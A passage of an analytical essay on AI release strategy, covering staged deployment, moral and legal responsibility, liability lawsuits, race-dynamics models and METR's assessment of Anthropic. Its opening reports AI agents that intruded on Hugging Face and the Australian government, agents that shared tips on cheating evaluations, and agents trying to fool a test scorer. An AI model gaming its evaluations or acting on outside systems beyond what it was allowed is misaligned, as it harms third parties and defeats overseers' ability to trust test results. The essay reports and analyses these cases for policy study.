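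There have probably been more incidents than these. Outsiders usually learn of one only if the developer notices and chooses to report it, or if the victim detects the intruder and someone traces the intrusion to the developer. Fortune (2026) described another case, in which OpenAI's agents took over a wiki site to share tips on cheating in their evaluations, and said it had renewed questions about how candid AI companies are about their models' failures. SSI has reported no incidents, but outsiders can't tell whether a company that publishes nothing has had any.

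### What a release plan leaves uncontrolled

Staging a release controls only when outsiders may choose to use a model, which is the last step in its development. Before that, the developer trains the model, tests it with weakened safeguards and often gives it to staff. In 2026, models affected outsiders before or apart from any release. Those affected included Hugging Face and the Australian government, which were not taking part in a preview and had not agreed to anything.

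Keeping a system private still prevents criminals from misusing it as customers, and it would have spared users ChatGPT's excessive flattery in April 2025. But the steps before release need their own controls, which are much the same whether the developer plans to release early, late or never: contained tests, staff who stop a run when an alert sounds, prompt notice to anyone affected, and investigators from outside the company.

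The Hugging Face investigation shows what such outsiders can add. On 21 July OpenAI said that its models had been trying to get the test's solutions. METR and Redwood Research read about 1,300 transcripts and found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mostly trying to fool the scorer. This suggests a different fix, because hiding the solutions better would not have removed that motive. But OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their review excluded the missed warnings of May and June.

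## Whether early release shares responsibility or shifts risk onto the public

Unlike Hugging Face, users of a released chatbot know that the system exists, and most can stop using it. Supporters of early release think this makes society a partner in managing AI, while critics think society gets very little from it except the risk.

### Four things a release can share

A release can share information about a system, power to decide what happens to it, the benefits of using it, and the losses when it fails. These may go to different people. For example, when OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o, users bore the risk almost at once, but OpenAI alone had decided to release it.

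On the standard account, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) sets out in *Designing Responsibility*, people are morally responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Telling people about a risk removes only their ignorance. A family that knows about a new chemical plant upwind is still not responsible for a leak it could not have prevented. By the same reasoning, the public shares responsibility for the release of an AI system only where people can refuse the system, object with some effect, or change what the developer does.

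| Release | Who learns | Who decides | Who gains | Who pays if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI and four research partners, then anyone | OpenAI, until others published copies | Researchers and developers, who got a free model | Targets of spam or propaganda |
| General chatbot launch | Mainly the developer, from users' conversations | The developer | Users, and the developer through sales | Users and bystanders, then the developer if it settles or loses in court |
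| Project Glasswing | Anthropic and its partners, others later | Anthropic, which chose the partners | Partners and people who use their software | Maintainers, in time spent checking reports, and organisations left out |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, the American government and trusted partners, then the public | OpenAI, after the government asked for time | Partners, then all customers | Hugging Face, through a test separate from the release; otherwise as for any chatbot |

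Information and benefits spread fairly widely in these cases, but developers still made most of the decisions. The two Brown students who copied GPT-2 took some of the decision away from OpenAI, but nobody had chosen them to do it.

### The best case for sharing

Early release lets voters, journalists and legislators debate a system while rules can still affect later models. If a developer keeps its model private, it has the power to frame the subject, and the first public debate may come after the important choices. Early release also gives people the system's benefits. United Nations University's *The Great AI Release*, which mostly criticizes the speed of release, lists accessibility tools for disabled people and help for independent artists among the benefits that restricting AI to institutions would have prevented.

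Regulators can also take a real share in decisions about a released product by forcing its developer to change it. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked the service there. The company restored it about a month later with clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check.

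There are also faults that only outsiders find. In *LLMs beyond the lab*, Mollen (2025) gives several reasons why standard tests miss them. Tests tend to cover abilities that researchers already know about, and their results may not hold in a busy office or school. A test of "fairness" may measure something else, and no test of a model alone can measure its effect on employment. Users' complaints about GPT-4o's flattery gave OpenAI information it lacked and led it to withdraw the model.

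Early release sometimes shares responsibility. It gave both the Italian regulator and GPT-4o's users something to object to, but the regulator's power came from an existing privacy law, and the users had influence only because OpenAI chose to listen. Early release would share much less responsibility where no regulator has authority, or where the people harmed are few and unlikely to be heard.

### People who did not agree to the risk

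In a 2023 opinion piece in The Hill, *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi imagines a drug company announcing "gradual iterative deployment" of a drug with known safety problems. Nobody would accept this, since drug companies test on volunteers who have given informed consent, and must make a case that a drug is safe before selling it to the public.

The comparison with drug trials holds up fairly well, because those trials are also staged. A drug goes to a small group, then to larger ones, and companies keep studying it after it reaches the market. AI releases usually lack the consent that trial volunteers give and an outside authority that decides whether the next stage may begin. The comparison is weaker for effects that appear only with widespread use. A trial with a few thousand volunteers might show that a chatbot encourages delusions, but not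 what happens to schools when every pupil has one.

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, starts from that second problem. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), he calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience operating it to judge its benefits and risks. Introducing such a technology is therefore a social experiment, even if no one calls it that. He prefers small steps with monitoring to relying on prediction, which puts him close to the defenders of iterative deployment. But he adds that an experiment on society must meet ethical conditions as well as produce knowledge.

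Individual consent, the usual condition in medicine, works badly here. Nobody can list everyone a new technology will affect, and if they all had to agree, one person could veto a technology that would greatly benefit the rest. The information people would need to consent may also not exist yet. Van de Poel therefore replaces individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body, some influence for the people affected, and a way for them to withdraw. The last two, along with conditions on fairness, protect minorities from a majority willing to sacrifice them.

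Withdrawing from a trial is harder than closing an account. Mollen asks how people can opt out of a system that their employer or a government office is testing, and they may not even know about the test. Companies also keep much of what they learn secret for commercial reasons, so the people who took the risk may never see the results. The legal scholar Linnet Taylor similarly complains in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* that much regulation makes individuals responsible for AI safety, although they are the subjects of the experiment.

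Mollen limits his own argument to deliberate testing in real settings, and cites critics who think the idea of a social experiment is irrelevant to the ethics of technology or too broad to explain anything. They have a point, since almost any new product would qualify as a social experiment. But the conditions are worth applying even without the label, because a person harmed by an untested product has the same complaint whether or not the seller was running an experiment.

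### Sixteen conditions applied to a chatbot launch

Van de Poel derives sixteen conditions from the principles that govern medical research: do no harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and be just. The table applies these conditions to the launch of a general chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, and draws mainly on OpenAI's record.

| Condition | A general chatbot launch |
|---|---|
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks | Often fails: OpenAI had no test for flattery in April 2025 |
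| 2. Monitoring that respects privacy | Partly met: the developer sees conversations but not what follows from them |
| 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Largely met: OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day |
| 4. Reasonable containment of risks | Partly met: safeguards exist, and some users get round them |
| 5. Deliberate scaling up | Weakly met: a small trial, then everyone within two days |
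| 6. Flexibility, and no lock-in | Harder to meet as schools and firms come to depend on the product |
| 7. No damage to society's resilience | Unknown: people may lose skills they would need without it |
| 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefit | Met |
| 9. Clear division of responsibilities | Fails: courts are still working it out |
| 10. Informed subjects | Partly met for users, rarely for bystanders |
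| 11. Approval by a democratically legitimate body | Usually fails |
| 12. Subjects' influence over the experiment | Informal: complaints and bad publicity |
| 13. Subjects' ability to withdraw | Met for most users, not for bystanders |
| 14. Protection for vulnerable people | Disputed in court, especially for children |
| 15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits | Disputed |
| 16. Reversal of harm, or compensation | Deaths are irreversible, and compensation usually takes a lawsuit |

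A chatbot launch does best on the conditions about benefits and the developer's own control of the product. It does worst on those that require other people to have power or money. An open-weight release would do even worse on the third condition.

Van de Poel says the list is not a checklist and treats each condition as a duty that a stronger moral reason can override, so counting passes and failures would misuse the list. A developer could argue that a chatbot's benefits are urgent enough to justify a launch without democratic approval. The developer would then owe the public that argument, and urgency would not excuse failures that are easy to fix. OpenAI could easily have built a test for flattery, told users about the update and spread the launch over a few weeks.

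Approval is the hardest to obtain. The American government's request for time to assess GPT-5.6 came closer to it than anything in the earlier cases, but assessing dangerous capabilities doesn't establish whether the public wants the product. National approval also leaves out most users. Mathias Habib, whose family is suing OpenAI over his death, lived in Lebanon (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*), so neither he nor his parents would have had a say through an American election.

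### How blame spreads

When a released model does harm, many people have usually contributed. An engineer picked a training signal, a manager overruled the testers, another company built the model into an app, a user ignored a warning, and a regulator had not yet written a rule. Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about government, where so many officials shape each decision that it is hard to hold any one responsible.

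A common excuse in arguments about AI makes it harder to hold anyone responsible, namely that somebody else would have done it anyway. The Grover team gave a version of this excuse in 2019 when it published its largest fake-news generator, and companies give it whenever a rival is close behind. Thompson replies that if the excuse works for one person, it works for each of the others, so nobody would be responsible for something that several people did. He would still count a person's act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had the others not acted.

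A developer deciding whether to delay a release can reasonably consider that an equivalent model will be online next week, since waiting may then do little good. But if it releases first, it is still responsible for the consequences.

Thompson accepts the other excuse, ignorance, only when the ignorance was neither deliberate nor negligent. Under this standard, executives are still responsible for an error they did not foresee if they should have known that errors of that kind were likely. This is a problem for defenders of iterative deployment who argue that laboratory tests always miss something. A company that releases a model on that basis can say it did not know which fault would appear, but it can hardly say it did not expect one.

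A third way to avoid blaming anyone in particular is to hold society as a whole responsible, as a doctoral student did in the debate over GPT-2. Thompson writes, "If everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything about it". Blaming only the company has a similar drawback, because it treats the manager who overruled the warning and the tester who gave it as equally guilty or equally innocent.

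### Who pays: the American lawsuits

Courts have to decide who bears a loss even when moral blame for it is unclear. In the United States, people harmed by chatbots rely mainly on state law, arguing that the product was defective or that the developer was negligent or deceived them.

Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counted more than 20 suits pending against OpenAI in June. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, had settled claims against it. Courts had rejected attempts to defend chatbots under Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. That defence fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the replies.

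Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to mass shootings and suicides. The state wants to hold Altman personally liable, so the case will test whether an individual can be held legally responsible for a large organisation's actions. Eight more states sued on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI falsely assured parents and others that its products were safe, and hurried from one release to the next with too little testing. The states also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents, which would extend liability to harm done before release.

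These claims are about information as much as injury. If the states are right, OpenAI did not properly share even information, the first of the four things, and we cannot say that users who relied on its assurances accepted the risk.

Private plaintiffs sued in the same week. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents several of them, says Mathias Habib was 15 and had no history of mental illness when he died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Two of its clients, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. The group expects a San Francisco court to hear these cases with earlier ones in a joint proceeding, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, which concerns the design and release of GPT-4o. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reported on a suit in which another mother also blames the chatbot's design.

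These are allegations, and causation will be hard to prove. A plaintiff has to show that a conversation, rather than an illness or another event, led to the harm. The link is even weaker when a user attacks somebody else. A woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting. KQED reported on 1 December that the San Francisco families were still learning whether they could hold the company legally responsible.

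### Who pays: European law, contracts and insurance

The European Union has settled more of the liability question in advance. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but need not prove that anyone was careless. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over careless conduct, but abandoned it in 2025.

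Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. A developer might argue that it is not liable for defects that could only be discovered through use. But the defence fails if anyone could have discovered the defect while the manufacturer controlled the product, even if the manufacturer did not know about it. A company that hosts a model controls it for as long as people use it, so it would struggle to use the defence after users had started posting examples of the defect. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so people harmed by a hobbyist's open-weight model may have nobody to sue under it.

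Contracts shift losses onto users. OpenAI's consumer terms in 2025 limited its liability to the larger of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous year. When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company that year, the company argued that he had breached its terms of use, including the rule that minors need a parent's permission. The European directive bars companies from using contracts to limit what they owe an injured person. In both Europe and America, a contract with a user cannot bind a bystander.

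Insurance could spread the cost more widely, but insurers are wary because one bad AI update can affect hundreds of millions of people in the same weekend. Car crashes are easier to insure because they are mostly unrelated, so losses average out over thousands of them. From January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, offered them wording that excludes harm caused by generative AI from general business cover. If an insurer uses it, a business that puts a chatbot on its website may have to bear a loss it assumed was insured.

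Who pays for the harm also affects whether a company releases a system at all. In a hypothetical example, a release would earn the developer $60 million, give users $40 million of benefit and cause $150 million of harm. Another month of testing would cost $10 million and halve the harm. Society as a whole would lose $50 million from an immediate release and gain $15 million from a tested one.

If the developer expects to pay for less than about 13 per cent of the harm, releasing immediately is more profitable than testing. Between 13 per cent and two-thirds, testing first is most profitable for the developer and best for society. Above two-thirds, releasing nothing is most profitable, because the developer pays for most of the harm but cannot charge for all the benefit, and users lose a product worth having. Fairly modest liability can therefore make a company more careful. But many victims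 never sue, and those who do may wait years, so the share a company expects to pay could easily be below 13 per cent. Liability works worst for the largest dangers, since no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

### Ways to share the decision

Developers could hand over part of the release decision to others. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 Stanford report by Bommasani and colleagues, raised the idea of a neutral board that chooses a model's early users. Such a board would have answered the suspicion that Anthropic picked its Glasswing partners for commercial reasons. The developer would still decide whether to release the model at all. The board would also need its members and criteria in place beforehand, so that selecting users did not use up the defenders' head start.

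Companies have consulted the public mostly about AI models' behavior and values rather than their release. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each that year to develop democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. Neither exercise let participants delay a release. Salesforce held a consultation about a release in 2019, but the public took no part.

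*Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more demanding scheme, which turns van de Poel's conditions into procedures for trying out AI in schools. Researchers would consult the people affected, then run small controlled tests before moving to field trials. If early stages showed that the technology was creating dependence, the ethics committee might have to pass the decision to a public committee. The steps would be advisory while a teacher stays in charge and become compulsory once the teacher hands oversight to the AI.

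This lets people outside the project decide while they can still say no. It is practical because universities already have ethics committees that can refuse a study. Mollen points out that industry research often faces no such check. He adds that the EU's AI Act requires informed consent and a registered plan for some real-world trials of high-risk AI. A company launching a general chatbot doesn't need its users' informed consent, so a small declared trial can face a stricter rule than a launch to millions of people.

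Thompson proposes naming overseers before anything goes wrong and holding them responsible for finding and correcting faults in how an organisation works. They must be independent enough to resist pressure and know enough to see what is happening. He admits that these requirements conflict, because inside knowledge often comes from friendships with insiders.

In September 2026, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly proposed giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent work inside banks because the government requires it, and are backed by the threat of heavy fines. Evaluators invited by a company may earn a fraction of what its staff earn, and would sooner or later apply for jobs there. Karpf is right that invited evaluators have less power, but they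 can still uncover a good deal, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI. Evaluators who can publish findings but cannot delay a launch inform the public but leave the launch decision with the company.

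## What delay and disclosure cost a developer

A company that sets its own launch date will weigh an evaluator's warning against what it would lose by acting on it. A developer that delays a release loses customers, revenue and the data that users generate. Disclosure shows rivals what is possible and sometimes how to do it, and gives critics, regulators and investors material to use against the company. A developer can do either without the other. It could hold a model back for a year and explain nothing, or release it on the day training ends and publish everything it learned.

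### What waiting has cost so far

Google had shown a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from the general public. OpenAI released ChatGPT first, in November 2022, and Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks. Google then hurried to announce its own chatbot, Bard, the following February. Bard made a factual error about a telescope in its first advertisement, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day.

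But the loss was not permanent. Three years later, Altman declared a "Code Red" at OpenAI because Google's Gemini had passed ChatGPT on important benchmarks (Qi, 2026, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*). Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, had warned in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that there may be no lasting advantage in being first. Companies that enter a market later can build on the leader's research, see what customers want, and wait until the regulations are clearer.

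A developer can also lose more by waiting once a rival has released a competing model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that matched OpenAI's o1 on key benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by almost a fifth. Altman called the new competitor invigorating and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

Raschka estimates that the best open-weight model trails the best closed one by about three months. If a developer spends those three months on extra checks, an equivalent model may be available for free by the time it starts charging for its own. This assumes that open-weight developers can catch up without studying the released model. If they can't, the delay holds them back too.

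More than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition of July 2026, which cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company could slow down alone, according to Axios. This claim is somewhat more credible from people asking for a slowdown than from an executive explaining why there hasn't been one.

### Why firms release before the best date

In a preprint, Qi tries to work out how far competition moves a release date. In the model, two firms start work at the same time and each chooses when to release its system. Quality depends only on development time, with diminishing returns. A better system is worth more to customers and does less harm, and a perfect one does none. The firm that releases first takes a fixed, larger share of the market. Both firms prefer money now to money later.

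A firm with no rival would wait to release its system until another week of improvement was worth less to it than getting paid a week sooner. In Qi's worked example, the firm would release at 2.40 units of time. The best release time for society, once harm is also counted, is 2.64.

With two firms, neither can safely wait that long. If both plan to release at 2.40 and split the market, either can take 70 per cent of it by releasing slightly earlier. The other then has reason to plan an even earlier release, and the dates keep moving forward until releasing first with a poor product earns no more than releasing later with a good one and 30 per cent of the market. In the example, this happens at 0.38, less than a sixth of the time a lone firm would take.

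The result depends heavily on the advantage of going first. Solving Qi's equation for other market shares gives the following dates. Harm is shown as a percentage of the harm a firm would cause by releasing at time zero.

| First firm's share of the market | Date of first release | Harm from that release |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no advantage) | 2.40 | 0.8% |
| 55% | 1.05 | 12% |
| 60% | 0.72 | 24% |
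| 70% | 0.38 | 46% |
| 80% | 0.20 | 67% |

A small advantage causes most of the reduction in development time, since a 55–45 split cuts it by more than half. In this example, nearly all of the reduction comes from the race, because a lone firm that cared nothing about harm would still release at 2.40, close to the social optimum.

I would not apply that last conclusion to real systems, because it depends on the assumption that longer development always makes a system safer.

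Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a counterexample, because more training made it better at finding software flaws and therefore more dangerous to release. The basic model also leaves out learning from use, which is the main argument for early release.

Qi tests four remedies in the same example. Welfare here is the value to customers minus the harm.

| Remedy | Date of release | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
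| None | 0.38 | −0.59 |
| A tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| A joint commitment to wait that firms cannot break unnoticed | 2.40 | 0.70 |
| A minimum standard of quality | 2.64 | 0.71 |
| A compulsory wait of 0.19 between submitting a model and releasing it | 0.38 | −1.14 |

The tax gives firms a reason to care about harm, but they still fear coming second, so it closes only 54 per cent of the welfare gap. The standard works best because a firm that cannot release a poor model gains nothing by rushing. A promise to wait has no effect unless rivals can detect and punish a breach.

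Qi's equations do not support the result Qi calls the most striking, that compulsory waits lead firms to release worse products. Qi argues that firms submit their models earlier to make up for the wait, which leaves less time to improve them because work must stop on submission. But a fixed wait postpones the income of leader and follower equally, which shrinks both payoffs in the same proportion. Leading and following are therefore still equally attractive at 0.38, so firms would submit the same model at 0.38 as before and release it at 0.57. Qi reaches this step in the appendix but then subtracts the wait from the submission date anyway. Qi does concede that a wait would help if developers could keep improving the model during it.

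The prediction that rivals will release almost together has a similar problem. Qi cites November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released leading models in less than two weeks. In the example, though, a firm whose rival releases at time 0.38 earns about 0.15 by releasing at the same moment and 0.21 by waiting until 2.40, so the equations imply that one firm rushes and the other waits. The central claim holds despite both errors, because the fear of coming second still brings the first release forward.

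More competitors make this worse. With a third firm, the first release in the example moves from 0.38 to about 0.17. Qi concludes that competition policy and safety may conflict. However, the size of the effect depends on the odd assumption that the leader keeps 70 per cent of the market no matter how many rivals it has.

In an extension, Qi allows staged release, where a narrow launch reveals something about the harm before a wider launch. The best policy is then to start narrow, and doing so is more valuable when the harm is more uncertain. But the developer loses part of the reward for being first with each stage, so a stronger first-mover advantage leads to fewer and shorter stages.

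### A game with two developers

A simpler example shows why two companies may both release early even though both would prefer to wait. The numbers are made up, and higher numbers are better for the company.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer waits** | 3 each | Developer 1, rival 4 |
| **Developer releases early** | Developer 4, rival 1 | 2 each |

Releasing early earns a company 4 instead of 3 if its rival waits, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival also releases early. Early release is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, so both companies release early and earn 2 each, when each would have earned 3 if both had waited.

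A penalty above 1 for releasing early reverses this. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, a developer that releases early earns 2.5 if its rival waits and 0.5 if its rival also releases early, and waiting is better in both cases. A court or regulator could impose the penalty, or customers could impose it by leaving.

Companies also face this choice repeatedly, which gives them another reason to wait. Suppose each company waits until the other releases early, then releases early in every later round. The first to release early gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. Let *w* be the value of a payoff next round relative to the same payoff today. Waiting forever is worth 3/(1 − *w*) and releasing early is worth 4 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*), so waiting is at least as good if *w* is 0.5 or more.

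That assumes the rival notices at once. If a developer gains from cheating for three rounds before the rival detects it and responds, the condition becomes *w*³ ≥ 0.5, so *w* must be at least 0.79. With six rounds it would be 0.89. A public launch is hard to miss, but a company can break a promise about training, testing or internal use without anyone outside knowing for months, so agreements about those are much harder to sustain than agreements about release dates.

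Repeated interaction doesn't help sustain cooperation if the companies expect a last round. A developer that thinks the next system will put it permanently ahead has no reason to fear retaliation afterwards. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that very rapid progress would make a repeated game more like a one-shot game.

They list five things that make cooperation easier: more trust that the other side will cooperate, a larger gain from cooperating together, a smaller loss from cooperating when the other side doesn't, a smaller gain from exploiting a cooperator, and a worse result when everyone defects. These have quite different effects in the game above.

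| Change to the payoffs | When waiting becomes the better choice |
|---|---|
| None | Never, however much the developer trusts its rival |
| Waiting together earns 4.5, not 3 | If the rival is more than 67% likely to wait |
| Releasing early alone earns 2.5, not 4 | If the rival is more than 67% likely to wait |
| As in the row above, and waiting alone earns 1.8, not 1 | If the rival is more than 29% likely to wait |
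| Releasing early alone earns 2.5, and releasing early together earns 1.2, not 2 | If the rival is more than 29% likely to wait |

Trust doesn't help in the original game because a company that is certain its rival will wait still does better by releasing early. It starts to matter once the payoffs change. Protecting a company that waits while its rival releases isn't enough by itself to make waiting the better choice, at least with this amount of protection. But it greatly reduces the trust needed once the gain from releasing early is smaller.

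Askell and colleagues say that customers, regulators and courts already change payoffs in these ways in other industries, and that this is why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety. Customers can change payoffs only if they can tell a safe product from an unsafe one, and with AI they mostly can't. The paper also recommends opening development to oversight, which helps in the repeated game by shortening the time that cheating goes unnoticed.

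The game includes only the companies' payoffs. Companies in a price war would also be better off cooperating, but their customers benefit when they don't. An agreement among AI developers to release late could protect the public or just deprive it of a useful product, depending on how the developers use the extra time.

### What rivals learn from a release

Releasing a model shows rivals what is possible, even if the developer doesn't disclose its methods. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 but hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage among other concerns. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. Mark Chen of OpenAI said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

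Rivals can also learn from a model's output. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In March 2023, Stanford researchers used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples for less than $500, then trained a small Meta model on them for under $100 more. The result, Alpaca, behaved much like the OpenAI model in their short comparison.

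Later that year, researchers at Berkeley found that such copies had picked up ChatGPT's confident style, which fooled human raters at first, but had gained little accuracy on tasks that the copied examples did not cover.

Copying a model's written-out reasoning seems to transfer more of its ability. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced mainly with R1. One with 32 billion parameters solved 73 per cent of the problems in a hard mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's answers, solved 47 per cent. DeepSeek was copying its own model with full access to the reasoning, so the result is closer to an upper limit on what an outside rival could do. It also helps explain why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning.

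OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of the model's release. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accused, and neither showed how much of those companies' progress came from copying.

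If copying matters this much, developers have a commercial reason to limit previews. Checking customers' identities and watching for suspicious use deter both hackers and people trying to copy the model. Outsiders therefore can't infer from a restricted release that the developer was worried about safety. OpenAI met with doubts about its motives when it restricted the release of GPT-2.

### When knowing more about rivals raises the danger

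Disclosure can also harm society if it makes a race closer. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that more openness would mostly do good in the short term, but he worried about the final stages of a race to superintelligence, when more teams would be close to the front if everyone had the same algorithms. If the leader needs six months to build and test a way of controlling its system, it can take that time with a year's lead, but with only a month's lead it would have to give up first place, possibly to someone less careful. A safety measure that makes a system slower presents the same problem.

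Although Bostrom's argument favours some secrecy, he thought openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good, and he wanted outsiders to be able to contribute to safety work and supervise a project's plans. Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI. Secrecy also hurts the company, because talented researchers like to work where they can publish and make a name for themselves.

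Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that teams may take greater risks when they know more about one another. In their model, each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first AI. A safety level of 0.7 gives that AI a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much teams hate to lose, from 0, where they don't mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

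The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and maximum skill (μ) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the top row, two teams that don't know their own or each other's skill have no reason to cut corners. Doing so would slightly raise a team's chance of winning, but it would also add risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. Once each team knows its own skill, a weak team knows that it needs to take risks to win. When the teams also know each other's skill, the danger comes from close races. A leader that is ahead by 0.3 can choose a safety level of at most 0.3, because above that its rival would gain by cutting corners to overtake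 it.

Sharing information helps in the bottom row, where skill matters less, so cutting corners can easily decide the race, and the teams are less hostile. A team that knows only its own skill has to allow for a rival just behind it, while a team that can see it is well ahead has room to be careful. It is still safest if no team knows any team's skill, including its own, but companies that publish benchmark scores and sell their models cannot return to that state.

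The model covers a single race in which only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas real developers take risks before anyone has won. It also considers only information about skill, not about whether rivals have kept their safety promises. Askell and colleagues argue that transparency about those promises builds the trust needed for cooperation. A sensible policy would then be to disclose a lot about safety and less about methods, but this is difficult because evidence of danger is often also evidence of capability.

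### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

A recent case shows how hard the two are to separate. From August to October 2026, staff from METR, the evaluator that had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, worked inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. After holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data, they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

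Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material.

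The stated reason for the redactions is plausible. A rival that knew which bottlenecks Anthropic had overcome could save months, which Bostrom would say tightens the race. But Anthropic allowed METR to publish the headline figure, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, that kind of information makes rivals take risks, so the redactions protect Anthropic's lead better than they protect the public from a race.

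The company had other reasons to be careful about what it said. In August it had told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and called exceeding two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

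METR could make that criticism only because Anthropic had given it access. A company that admits no evaluators avoids both leaks and embarrassment, so the most open developers tend to attract the most detailed criticism. METR secured the right to say when redactions affected its findings, which at least tells readers what they are missing, but it acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions. Karpf's worry about evaluators who might want jobs at the companies they inspect was plausible. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

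A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must also describe its risks to investors in a filing called an S-1. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the filing still played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, because Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal business. Both accounts can be right, since a company has a legal reason to mention the worst outcome even if it has a financial reason not to dwell on it.

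### Reasons to keep the best model at home

Delaying release also benefits the developer when a model is good at AI research, since the company can use it to build the next one in the meantime. METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers saw "signs of life".

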